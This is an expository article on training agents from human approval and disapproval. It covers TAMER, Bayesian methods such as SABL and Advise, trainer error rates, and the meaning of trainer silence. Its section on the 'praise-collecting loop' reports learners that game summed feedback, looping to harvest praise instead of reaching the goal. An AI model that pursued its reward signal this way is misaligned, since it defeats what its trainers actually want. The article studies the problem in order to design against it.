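# Learning Agent Behaviour from Human Feedback with Explicit Models of the Trainer

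## Two ways to read a trainer's praise and criticism

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a person, the trainer, watches a computer program, the learner, and trains it by signalling approval or disapproval of what it does. The trainer needs no programming skill and need not be good at the task, since judging a performance is often easier than giving one. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the trainer to a sports coach, who cannot play at the athlete's level but whose comments still help.

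The trainer presses a "good" button, presses a "bad" one, or does nothing, and gives no reasons. The designer of the learner therefore has to decide what each signal means, and there have been two main answers. One treats each signal as an amount of reward, and the learner tries to get as much reward as it can. The other treats each signal as evidence about what the trainer wants, and the learner weighs it, allowing for the chance that it is wrong.

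### A dog, a rat and three possible responses

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a small task that makes the vocabulary concrete. A cartoon dog stands in the middle of a field. Every two seconds, a rat appears at one of twelve points, three along each edge of the screen, and the dog runs towards one of the four edges. If the dog runs towards the rat's edge, the rat flees. Otherwise, the rat enters the field and disappears. Trainers know that the dog should chase the rats away, but the dog starts without that information.

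This example has twelve situations and four actions. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, or with what probability. Even an example this small has 4¹² deterministic policies, about 16.8 million. The trainer has one of them in mind, called the target policy. After each run, the trainer can give explicit feedback, which is either approval or disapproval, or stay silent.

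Where the dog runs has no effect on where the next rat appears. A task like this, in which the learner sees a situation, acts once and then faces a new situation that does not depend on its action, is called a contextual bandit. In a sequential task, actions affect what comes next. For example, a dog that turns off a garden path into the flower bed then has to get out of it. Sequential tasks are usually formalized as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward.

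### Feedback as a number

Reinforcement learning is the standard method for such processes. The program adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it collects over time. A designer can code praise as a positive number and criticism as a negative one, and feed these numbers to a reinforcement learning algorithm in place of a game score.

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues did this in a public chat room in 2000. Their software agent, COBOT, ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Every few minutes it chose among nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users to each other or keeping quiet. Users could direct the verbs "reward" and "punish" at it, and playful verbs like "hug" and "spank" counted as smaller rewards and punishments. COBOT credited all feedback to its most recent action. In five months it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments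 from 254 users. It learned the tastes of several users who had clear ones.

Its average reward nevertheless went down, which would mean failure in an ordinary reinforcement learning experiment. Isbell and colleagues thought instead that average reward was a poor measure of whether users were satisfied. Users got bored with actions they had once liked, and satisfied users tended to stop sending feedback.

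Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, kept the numbers but dropped the long-run total. Their method, TAMER (short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), starts from the observation that an attentive trainer has already thought about where an action leads before pressing the button. The signal can therefore serve as a direct label on recent behaviour, and the learner's job becomes regression, the fitting of a function to numerical data. Write H(s, a) for the feedback the trainer would give to action a in situation s, and Ĥ(s, a) for the learner's current estimate of it. At every time step the program does the following:

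1. It reads the feedback h that has arrived since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, it computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) for the previous situation and action, and shifts Ĥ to make that error smaller.
3. It looks at the new situation and takes the action with the highest Ĥ.

In the dog's case, Ĥ could be a table of 48 numbers, one for each pairing of situation and action, all starting at zero. Suppose each correction halves the error. A rat comes from the left, the dog runs right, and the trainer disapproves (h = −1), so the entry for running right drops to −0.5. The other three actions are still at zero, so the dog tries one of them the next time this rat appears. If it runs left and earns approval, that entry rises to 0.5, and a second approval raises it to 0.75. Criticism alone leads the learner to try new actions, which is why Knox and Stone found that their agents needed no separate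 mechanism for exploring. Their implementations used weighted features of the situation instead of a table, so feedback in one situation also changed predictions in similar ones.

Step 2 skips the update when h is zero because, according to Knox and Stone, a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention or left, happy with the result.

Two seconds between rats leaves the trainer time to respond to each run. Many tasks are faster. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one, a new action came about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assume that nobody can respond in under 200. Some earlier action must have prompted the signal, and the program cannot tell which. This is the problem of credit assignment for delayed feedback. TAMER handles it with a probability density f over the trainer's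 delay. The credit for a time step that lasted from t₁ to t₂ seconds ago is the probability that the delay falls in that interval:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t₁ to t₂

For Mountain Car, f was uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step (0 to 0.15 seconds ago) gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The program predicts the feedback for this weighted mixture of steps, compares the prediction with h, and corrects each step's contribution in proportion to its credit.

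Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game its agents were clearing about 66 lines per game, while the strongest automatic methods were clearing almost none at the same stage. Those methods went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, so TAMER's advantage was early in training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates methods that add a signal to an existing task reward from methods that replace the reward. TAMER belongs to the second group because its training did not use the game's score.

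*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to raw video by making Ĥ a neural network. The network minimises a weighted squared error, w · [Ĥ(s, a) − h]², where w is the credit just described, now assuming a delay uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 4 seconds. At 20 frames per second, each button press therefore applies to about 76 frames. To compensate for scarce feedback, the image-processing layers first learn to compress game screens without a trainer. The program also stores every feedback signal and trains on the stored signals every 10 time steps, while trainers give new feedback only about every 25.

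Nine trainers spent 15 minutes each teaching this system the Atari game Bowling. The average learner passed the trainers' average score after seven minutes, and six of the nine trainers ended with a learner that bowled better than they did. Five other trainers used the original linear version, and none got a useful policy from it. The comparison between the two versions is a little loose because they differ in several respects, but the results support the claim that trainers can teach a skill they lack.

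### The praise-collecting loop

A TAMER agent considers only the next feedback signal, because planning for later praise from a human trainer can lead to very poor behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, ignoring later rewards would be short-sighted.

Take a dog that should walk along a garden path and into the house. It is at the door. Going in earns a treat worth 1 and ends the session. Alternatively the dog can double back through the flower bed, take two scoldings of −0.5, rejoin the path, collect four praises of +0.5 for walking nicely, and arrive at the door again. The lap brings in −1 + 2 = +1. A learner that maximises the plain sum of feedback (γ = 1) will never go inside, since it can run another lap and then another, and no treat of finite size makes up for that. Discounting weakens the pull. With discount factor γ, circling for ever is worth

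[−0.5(1 + γ) + 0.5(γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵)] / (1 − γ⁶)

At γ = 0.99 this comes to about 16, compared with 1 for going in. At γ = 0.9 it is about 0.94, so the dog slightly prefers the house. At γ = 0 only the immediate rewards count, which are −0.5 and 1 for going in.

People do give feedback like this. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had 39 people respond to every possible move of a cartoon dog in a small garden, on a scale from −1 to +1. One six-step route that cuts through the flower bed and returns to its starting point earned an average total of +1.20, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a positive total. None of them wanted the dog to walk in circles. They praised the good steps and scolded the bad ones, and the praise usually added up to more than the scolding.

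Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the problem of positive circuits and trace it to trainers giving more praise than criticism, as 45 of 46 people who had trained TAMER learners on Tetris or Mountain Car did. They then took the feedback models learned from 19 Mountain Car trainers and used each as the reward function for a reinforcement learner, at a range of discount factors. All 19 models produced the worst possible performance at γ = 1, as did 18 of them at γ = 0.99, with the car never reaching the top within the time limit. For every trainer, the predicted praise per episode was higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the learners were succeeding at the objective their designers had set. These trainers had worked with a learner that maximized only immediate feedback, and they might have behaved differently with one that planned ahead, so Knox and Stone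 ran a second experiment in which people trained the planning learner directly. They concluded from both experiments that tasks of this type need heavy discounting.

Designers seem to have found this out by trial and error. Discount factors below 0.9 are rare in ordinary reinforcement learning, yet Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, list values of 0.7 for COBOT and 0.75 for two later systems, and they say nobody had pointed out the pattern before. The drawback of heavy discounting is that a learner that considers only the next signal can learn a policy but not a goal, so it cannot work out another route if something blocks the path to the house. Knox and Stone recovered some of this ability by letting the task continue after the learner reaches the goal, so that entering the house no longer ends the praise. This reduced the problem, and removed it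 in some simple tasks. The problem returned when the learner updated its estimates mainly for states close to its current position, which is how learners in larger problems are likely to work.

The dog chasing rats cannot fall into such a loop, because nothing it does affects the next rat. Any problem with reading feedback as a number in that task must be a different one.

### Feedback as evidence about a target policy

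On the second reading the trainer has a target policy in mind, and each signal depends, not quite reliably, on whether the learner's action agrees with it. The learner's task is to work backwards from the signals to the policy. Bayes' rule is the formula for doing so:

P(target | feedback) = P(feedback | target) × P(target) / P(feedback)

P(target) is the prior, the probability the learner gave to a candidate policy before it received the signal. P(feedback | target) is the probability that the trainer would send this signal after this action if the trainer wanted that policy. The trainer model is the formula for this probability. The result on the left is the posterior, and P(feedback) scales the posteriors so that they add up to 1.

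Suppose a rat comes from the left, the dog runs left, and the trainer approves. Before this feedback, each of the dog's four actions has probability 0.25 of being the right one for this rat. Assume a trainer model in which the person always responds and sends the wrong signal one time in ten.

| Right action for this rat | Prior | Probability of approval if so | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
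| Left | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Right | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| Up | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| Down | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.083 |

The products add up to 0.3, and dividing each by 0.3 gives the last column. One approval has raised the probability of "left" from 25% to 75%. Had the trainer disapproved, "left" would have fallen to about 4% and each of the others would have risen to about 32%. Approval is much more informative than disapproval here because it points to one action out of four, while disapproval mostly rules one out. This difference follows from the calculation without being built in, whereas a learner that scores praise as +1 and criticism as −1 gives them equal weight.

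The learner can do this with twelve separate tables of four probabilities, one for each rat, instead of going through 16.8 million policies. This works if the trainer's response to a run depends only on which action is right for that rat, and if the learner's initial probabilities treat the situations as independent. Loftin and colleagues use this arrangement in their algorithm SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning). For each rat, the dog takes the action with the highest probability in that rat's table.

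The numbers in such a table mean something different from TAMER's. A higher Ĥ means the learner expects more approval for an action, while a higher posterior means the action is more likely to be the right one, with no degrees of rightness. This loses some information. A trainer who says "good" to one run and "great!" to another may well be ranking them, and a numerical learner can use that ranking directly. Loftin and colleagues reply that strong or repeated signals could equally show frustration, or how the session is going overall. They add that a Bayesian learner could treat a strong signal as less likely to be a slip. Their own studies allowed a single strength of signal and counted only the last one given to each run, which lets a trainer correct a wrong press immediately.

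A learner that treats feedback as evidence about which actions are right doesn't try to accumulate praise, so it has no reason to repeat the loop in the garden. The scoldings are evidence that the steps into the flower bed are wrong, and the learner stops taking them. TAMER also avoids the loop, because it doesn't consider future feedback when choosing an action. The loop is therefore an argument against maximising summed praise, but it gives no reason to prefer Bayes' rule to TAMER.

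### What makes a model of the trainer explicit

TAMER models the trainer in the sense that Ĥ predicts what a particular person will do, and it can do so well. But it doesn't explain why the person does it. The program has no target policy, so it contains no account of how wanting a certain behaviour leads someone to approve, disapprove or give no feedback. Advise, SABL and the related algorithms use an explicit model of this, which is a formula for the probability of each response given the action and what the trainer wants.

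If a trainer praises correct runs and says nothing about wrong ones, TAMER learns from the praise and ignores the silences. A learner whose trainer model includes this habit can treat each silence as evidence that the dog ran the wrong way. Another trainer might praise less as the dog gets better. Knox and Stone suspected that people do this and called the trainer's feedback function a "moving target". They therefore chose a regression method that can follow a changing function. This method will follow the decline in praise, but it cannot attribute the decline to the dog's progress.

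The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because TAMER's delay density is an explicit assumption about how people behave, even though it concerns only their reaction times. An explicit model of the trainer can also be wrong, and the learner then draws confident conclusions from a false model. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to read feedback: as a label on the action (Advise), as a reward function (TAMER), and as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour (a method called COACH). It cites experiments with artificial feedback in which an algorithm's convergence depended critically on whether the feedback was of the kind the algorithm assumed.

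Anyone who specifies a trainer model makes an assumption about each of six matters, either explicitly or by leaving it out.

- Errors. People misjudge runs and press wrong buttons. If the model puts the chance of this at zero, one mistaken disapproval gives the right action a posterior of zero, and no amount of later praise can bring it back.
- Silence. It may mean nothing, as in TAMER, or it may hint at approval or disapproval. Counting it as a reward of zero is a choice as well. Loftin and colleagues point out that a learner of that type, which they modelled on COBOT, will gradually forget an action's good record once the trainer stops praising it.
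- Grading. A rat appears at the top end of the left edge and the dog runs up. Some trainers will call that wrong, and others will think it close enough to encourage.
- Dependence on the learner. The same run may earn praise from a trainer on the first day and a shrug on the fifth. One way to express this uses the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here Q is the total reward to expect after taking action a and then following the current policy, and V is the total to expect from following the current policy throughout. As the policy improves V rises, and the advantage of a good action shrinks towards zero.
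- Intent. The trainer may be reporting a verdict on the action, or may be choosing whichever signal will move the learner in the right direction. The experiments of Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, bear on what people think their signals do.
- Timing. The model must connect each signal to an action. SABL assigns it to the run in progress, which looks safe with two seconds per rat, yet one of the people who trained the dog complained that "my timing was off on the reward and punishment", and the formulas in SABL make no allowance for that.

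## Allowing for mistaken feedback

The probabilities in the dog's table assumed a trainer who sends the wrong signal one time in ten. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced Advise, an algorithm that uses such an error rate to interpret feedback. After an action, the trainer may label it "right" or "wrong" to indicate whether it was the best action. Each label is correct with probability C, called the consistency of the feedback, so the error rate ε is 1 − C. They assume that the trainer always knows the right answer, and that mistakes come from noise between what the trainer means and what the learner receives.

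Unlike the dog, an Advise learner also gets reward from the task itself, such as points in a game. It could learn from this reward alone, and the trainer's labels are meant to speed up its learning. The trainer's silence has no effect on the learner.

### From labels to a probability

Take one action in one situation, with u "right" labels and v "wrong" ones. If the action is good, the probability of getting these labels is proportional to C^u (1−C)^v. If it is bad, the "wrong" labels are the correct ones, and the probability is proportional to C^v (1−C)^u. Suppose good and bad were equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives

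P(good) = C^u (1−C)^v / [C^u (1−C)^v + C^v (1−C)^u]

Dividing top and bottom by C^v (1−C)^v leaves only the difference between the two counts, Δ = u − v:

P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. A single "right" label gives 0.8, and two net "wrong" labels give 0.06. If the trainer is barely more accurate than chance, with C = 0.55, two net "right" labels raise the probability only to 0.60.

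Two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones have the same effect as twelve "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones. That is correct if C is 0.8. But a trainer that reliable would hardly ever call a good action wrong ten times out of 22, so such a record strongly suggests that C is not 0.8. The learner cannot use this evidence to correct C, because C is fixed in advance.

This formula judges each action separately. In their experiments Griffith and colleagues instead assumed that the trainer has exactly one best action in mind for each situation. The candidates are then "this action is good and all the others are bad", one candidate per action:

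P(a is best) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1−C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

This simplifies to [C/(1−C)]^Δ(a) when we divide by (1−C) raised to the sum of all the Δs, which is the same for every candidate. Each net "right" label therefore multiplies an action's weight by C/(1−C), which is 4 when C is 0.8. With four actions and two net "right" labels on one of them, the weights are 16, 1, 1 and 1, so the labelled action has probability 16/19, or 0.84. This is lower than 0.94 because the action started at probability 1/4 instead of 1/2. For C = 0.9 and one approval, the weights are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the approved action has probability 9/12, the 75% in the dog's table.

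The assumption makes each label more informative, since "right" for one action counts against the rest, but it is often false. In the reviews published by the machine learning conference NIPS, one reviewer of *Policy Shaping* found the assumption too strong. Griffith and colleagues replied that if a trainer approves of several actions, all of them still become more likely than the bad ones, but more slowly.

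### Combining the labels with the score

The learner's other source of information is the reward. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over the long-run reward of each action. The program draws a sample from every action's distribution, many times over, and counts how often each action comes out on top. These frequencies form a policy, π_R. The probabilities from the labels form another, π_F, and Advise multiplies them:

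π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

Suppose the reward so far gives four actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the trainer, with C = 0.8, has labelled the third action right once. The products are proportional to 0.4, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, so the third action's probability rises from 20% to 50%. At C = 0.5, labels would not change the probabilities.

Griffith and colleagues take the product rule from Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011), in *Combining probabilities*, a technical note for astronomers who classify stars from several kinds of measurement. The full rule is

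P(best | labels, rewards) ∝ P(best | labels) × P(best | rewards) / P(best)

Dividing by the prior is necessary because both factors contain it and it should count only once. If every action starts out equally likely, the division makes no difference after rescaling, but if the designer has built in a preference for some actions, leaving it out counts that preference twice.

The rule also requires the labels and the rewards to be independent once we know which action is best. A trainer who watches the score and calls an action wrong whenever points drop breaks this condition, because the learner then counts the same evidence twice. The labels and rewards must also be evidence about the same target policy. A trainer who wants Pac-Man to take a safe, slow route in a game that rewards speed has a different target policy, so their labels aren't random mistakes.

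Finally, π_R has to be a fair estimate of the learner's uncertainty. Bayesian Q-learning tends to become certain too soon, so Griffith and colleagues tuned an extra exploration parameter by hand. They describe C as the only parameter of Advise, but the complete learner has others.

### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games. In Pac-Man, on a 5 × 5 grid, the player has to eat two pellets and avoid one ghost. In Frogger, on a 4 × 4 grid, the player has to cross a road with two cars and two water hazards. Winning adds 500 points, losing subtracts 500, and every step subtracts one. The trainer was simulated. Someone marked the best action in every state by hand, and a program issued labels with a chosen consistency C and a chosen likelihood L of giving a label. Where several actions were equally good, they took 10 points off all but one, so the assumption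 of a single best action always held.

The three methods compared with Advise each turn a label into a reward of +r or −r and store it in a table H. They also use an influence weight B, which rises by a constant b with each label and decays by a constant d at other times.

- Action biasing picks the action with the highest estimated long-run reward plus B × H.
- Control sharing takes the action with the highest H with probability B (capped at 1), and otherwise lets the learner choose as usual.
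- Reward shaping adds B × H to the game's own reward.

The table gives the total reward over 300 games relative to Bayesian Q-learning without a trainer, as a fraction of the maximum possible. Zero means the trainer made no difference. Each figure is an average of 500 runs.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1.0, C = 1.0) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
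| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Reduced consistency (L = 1.0, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1.0) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

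The header of the published table swaps the settings for reduced consistency and reduced frequency, almost certainly by mistake. The paper's text and learning curves pair reduced consistency with C = 0.55, and the text cites the column containing −2.87 as its most extreme example of reduced consistency. The results in the table also fit this reading. Labels that are right 55% of the time carry almost no information. Advise multiplies an action's weight by only 1.22 for each of these labels, so it performs as it would without a trainer. In control sharing, one label is enough to raise B to 1, so the learner hands control to a nearly random trainer.

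Action biasing clearly beats Advise in one case, Pac-Man with moderate feedback, where reward shaping also does slightly better than Advise. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing gives labels too much influence, but that labels were frequent enough in this case for that influence to push the learner towards the goal without trapping it in loops.

The comparison favours Advise somewhat, because Advise received the true value of C in every condition while the other methods kept constants tuned for perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues partly checked this by testing action biasing with different values of r. Values of 500 and 1000 both worked well with moderate feedback, but in Pac-Man with C = 0.55, 1000 pushed performance far below the baseline and zero worked best. The right size of r therefore depends on how reliable the trainer is, so a designer who sets r is implicitly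 guessing C.

Advise beat its three rivals more convincingly in a larger version of Frogger, with four cars and 33,360 states. It still learned faster than the baseline, while the rivals, with their constants unchanged, had almost no effect. Unlike C, the right rate of decay for B depends on how long the game takes to learn.

They also gave Advise wrong values of C when the true value was 0.8. An estimate of 0.55 wasted most of the feedback. An estimate of 1.0 made learning faster because a very high C makes the learner choose the action with the best net count. This is in effect a majority vote, which is usually right when each situation has many labels but would be wrong one time in five with only one label. In the full paper, Griffith and colleagues recommend the closest overestimate of C, but in a shorter version from the same year they advise getting as close to the true value as possible.

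### Are counted labels values again?

Griffith and colleagues present Advise as an alternative to converting feedback into rewards or values. A NIPS reviewer objected that subtracting the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones is such a conversion. Griffith and colleagues replied that Advise uses this difference, Δ, only to estimate how likely an action is to be the best one, and that Δ never enters the values the reinforcement learning algorithm computes.

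The algebra mostly supports the reviewer. Taking logarithms of the product gives

log π(a) = log π_R(a) + Δ(a) × log[C/(1−C)] + a constant

So every label raises or lowers an action's score by a fixed amount. Many learners choose actions by the Boltzmann rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is its estimated long-run reward and τ is a temperature that controls randomness. For such a learner, multiplying the action probabilities by the feedback policy is the same as adding τ × log[C/(1−C)] to Q for each net "right" label. This is a form of action biasing, which the reply to the reviewers calls the most similar method.

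Two differences remain. First, C determines the size of the bonus, which is 1.39τ at C = 0.8, 0.20τ at C = 0.55, zero at C = 0.5, and negative for a trainer who is wrong more often than right. Second, the bonus affects only the choice in the situation where the trainer gave the label. Reward shaping feeds labels into the long-run values and so can bring back the praise-collecting loop, as it did in Frogger when r was above 1. Action biasing also avoids this loop, so Advise adds only a principled size for the bonus. That is useful, but it is a smaller change than the claim of doing without values suggests.

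### Twenty-six people

A simulated trainer makes only the mistakes its programmer specifies. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) instead used feedback from 26 volunteers. After playing Pac-Man for five minutes, the volunteers watched recorded games and pressed "c" for a correct action or "b" for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move, which largely removed the problem of timing. The experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, so all the volunteers judged the same moves. The learner later practised over 1,000 games with a fixed set of labels.

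Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7 for everyone, to represent a person whose judgements are flawed but useful. They compared the volunteers with an oracle, a program that had learned one policy that always wins. The oracle approved of moves that matched this policy and criticised moves that didn't. They expected people to do worse. These are the learners' average scores over the 1,000 games, on two boards:

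| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

On board 2 the volunteers' labels improved the score twice as much as the oracle's, and on board 3 more than three times as much. Cederborg and colleagues looked through the labels and found that the oracle had criticised moves that were good ways to win because they weren't part of its own strategy, while the volunteers approved of several strategies. The oracle's labels still helped because they were reliable where only one move would escape the ghost.

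A trainer can be perfectly consistent with one good policy and still mislead the learner about other good ones. In the earlier experiments, taking 10 points off the alternatives had hidden this problem. It matters more here because Cederborg and colleagues used the formula that judges each action separately. Under that formula, an unlabelled action has a weight of 0.5 and no weight can exceed 1, so praise can at most double an action's chances relative to an unlabelled one, while repeated criticism can reduce them almost to zero.

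The explanation may not be complete, since the oracle also gave no label to moves that hadn't come up in its own training, and people and the oracle could have given different amounts of feedback. People's lead over the oracle looks solid. The published margins of error are very narrow because they treat 780 learning runs as independent, although the runs came from only 26 people. But even if all the variation in scores came from differences between people, the lead would be too large to be due to chance.

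The volunteers stayed silent after about 30% of moves. For a second round, Cederborg and colleagues mirrored the videos so that people wouldn't recognise them, and split the volunteers into two groups of 13. They told one group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and to press "c" only when sure that a move was the best. They told the other group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better, and to press "b" only for serious mistakes. The first group's labels were much less useful than the second group's, and no better than the oracle's. With 13 people per group, this difference is less certain than the human lead, but its direction was the same on both boards.

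Cederborg and colleagues then varied how the learner interpreted silence. Treating it as approval worked best, even for people who had been told that silence meant disapproval. But the recorded moves were much better than random ones, and labelling them all "good" also worked better than labelling them all "bad", so the result doesn't prove that people mean approval when they say nothing.

### Estimating C

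The value of 0.7 was a guess, and no single value will suit 26 people. An alternative is to learn C, but the labels alone are not enough to do so. If a situation has two actions and one is right, a trainer who prefers the first and is right 80% of the time produces the same pattern of labels as one who prefers the second and is wrong 80% of the time. This line of work uses the reward to tell these two trainers apart.

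Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, use expectation maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between guessing the hidden facts and re-estimating the parameter. An earlier paper on recognising people's activities from sensor data, *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019), had already extended Advise in this way. For each labelled action the program does the following:

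1. It starts with C = 0.5.
2. It computes P₁, the probability that the action is the best one, from the labels, the current C and the learner's own policy.
3. It sets C to [P₁ × (number of "right" labels) + (1 − P₁) × (number of "wrong" labels)] / (number of labels).
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until C stops changing.

Suppose an action has eight "right" labels and two "wrong" ones. If P₁ is 0.9, step 3 gives C = 0.74. If the rewards have made the action look bad and P₁ is 0.1, the same labels give C = 0.26. The program then averages these estimates over the situations it meets, giving more weight to those where it has more labels and has learned larger values.

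With several trainers, the learner multiplies their feedback policies together, which weights each label by log[C/(1−C)], using the C of the trainer who gave it. The weight is 2.20 for C = 0.9 and 0.41 for C = 0.6, so one label from a trainer with C = 0.9 outweighs five opposing labels from trainers with C = 0.6.

Yamagata and colleagues tried this in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers whose C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, each labelling a fifth of the moves. The estimates converged to the true values, and the learner did better than one that assumed 0.8 for all eight. In tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer with C = 0.2 was about as useful as one with C = 0.8, since a learner with an accurate value for C can reverse the labels of a trainer who is usually wrong. A learner that always assumed 0.8 did much worse when this was false.

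*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) replaces the single estimate of C with a probability distribution, which helps when labels are few. The learner that estimated C did well at all four true values tested (0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2). Not knowing C was still a disadvantage, since the best result came from the learner that assumed 0.8 when 0.8 was correct.

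Their learner also chooses which moves to have labelled, requesting labels after each game for those whose status is most uncertain. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, where the learner sets insulin doses, four simulated trainers with C of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 gave the labels. A virtual adult's blood sugar stayed in the target range 61% of the time without feedback, 80% with labels on random moves, and 89% with labels on uncertain ones. Choosing uncertain moves made almost no difference in Taxi, a game with many good routes, where a move can be uncertain just because several moves are equally good.

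These methods keep a separate count for each situation, so they work only if the learner returns to the same situations. *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, replaces the counts with a neural network that predicts from noisy labels whether an action is best. In simulation, the network's average performance over several settings matched or beat that of the methods it was compared with. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports successful learning in three tasks even with up to 40% of the feedback wrong.

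### When mistakes repeat

Every formula so far treats the labels as independent, each wrong with probability 1 − C. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is an approximation, since a person who misjudges a move once is probably more likely to misjudge it again.

Treating repeated labels as independent can make the learner far too confident. Suppose a trainer who is right about 80% of moves, and never changes their mind, calls a move good five times. The single-action formula, which assumes independent labels, gives odds of 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, that the move is good. But the last four labels only repeat the first, so the odds should still be 4 to 1. In one such case out of five the move is bad, yet the learner assigns a probability of almost 1 to its being good, and each repeated label raises that probability.

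Asking more people helps only if they don't share the misunderstanding. Bailer-Jones and Smith describe two students who sit different exams on the same morning. Their results look unrelated until we learn that both are rugby fans and there was a late match the night before. Similarly, two trainers who misread the rules of a game in the same way will agree, and a learner that multiplies their feedback policies will treat the agreement as confirmation.

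People are also inconsistent in the opposite direction. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected numerical ratings from 50 people in three games and found that they gave very different scores at different moments to stretches of play that looked nearly identical. Some inconsistency is deliberate. A NIPS reviewer of Advise pointed out that animal trainers reward a rat for approaching a chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Under Advise, the early "right" labels for approaching and the later "wrong" ones would cancel out. Griffith and colleagues answered that the labels only guide exploration, and that once the labels stop, the learner relies on what it has learned from the reward.

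Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, assume that a trainer's errors depend on the situation. A person who doesn't know how far a robot's arm can bend will give good advice except near the limits of its joints. Their program, REPaIR, checks labels against results. For each combination of situation, action and label, it stores the highest total reward of any episode containing that combination, rescaled so that the lowest stored total is 0 and the highest is 1. This number is the trust score for a "right" label, and one minus it is the score for a "wrong" label. REPaIR keeps labels with high scores, reverses those with very low scores and discards the rest. For example, if a trainer gives a "wrong" label to a move that occurred in one of the best episodes, REPaIR changes the label to "right".

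They tested it on a simulated task of sorting objects into two bins, with a trainer who was always right in some states and always wrong in the others. They compared policy shaping with REPaIR, at a fixed C of 0.8, against ordinary policy shaping at ten values of C. When labels were right in 40% of states, REPaIR beat all ten, which makes sense because no single C describes such a trainer. When labels were right in every state, it beat six and lost to three. In a second test, a robot arm learned to grasp a cup while a camera system supplied the labels. The gripper completely blocked the camera's view in a quarter of positions. REPaIR had the highest average, but with five runs per method the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

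REPaIR depends on a correct reward function, and Kessler Faulkner and colleagues point out that by the time the learner can tell from the rewards exactly which labels were wrong, it no longer needs the labels. Estimating reliability from reward can therefore help only when the learner has seen enough reward to learn something about the trainer but not enough to learn the whole task. The dog chasing rats gets no reward apart from its trainer's feedback, so if the trainer always gives the wrong feedback about one particular rat, the labels look exactly like those of a trainer who wants the dog to run that way.

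## What a trainer's silence says about an action

Advise learns nothing from actions that its trainer leaves unlabelled. Cederborg and colleagues gave silence the same meaning for all trainers, either by instructing them or by building the meaning into the learner. But trainers who get no such instructions still have habits. Silence suggests that an action was wrong if the trainer only praises, and that it was right if the trainer only scolds.

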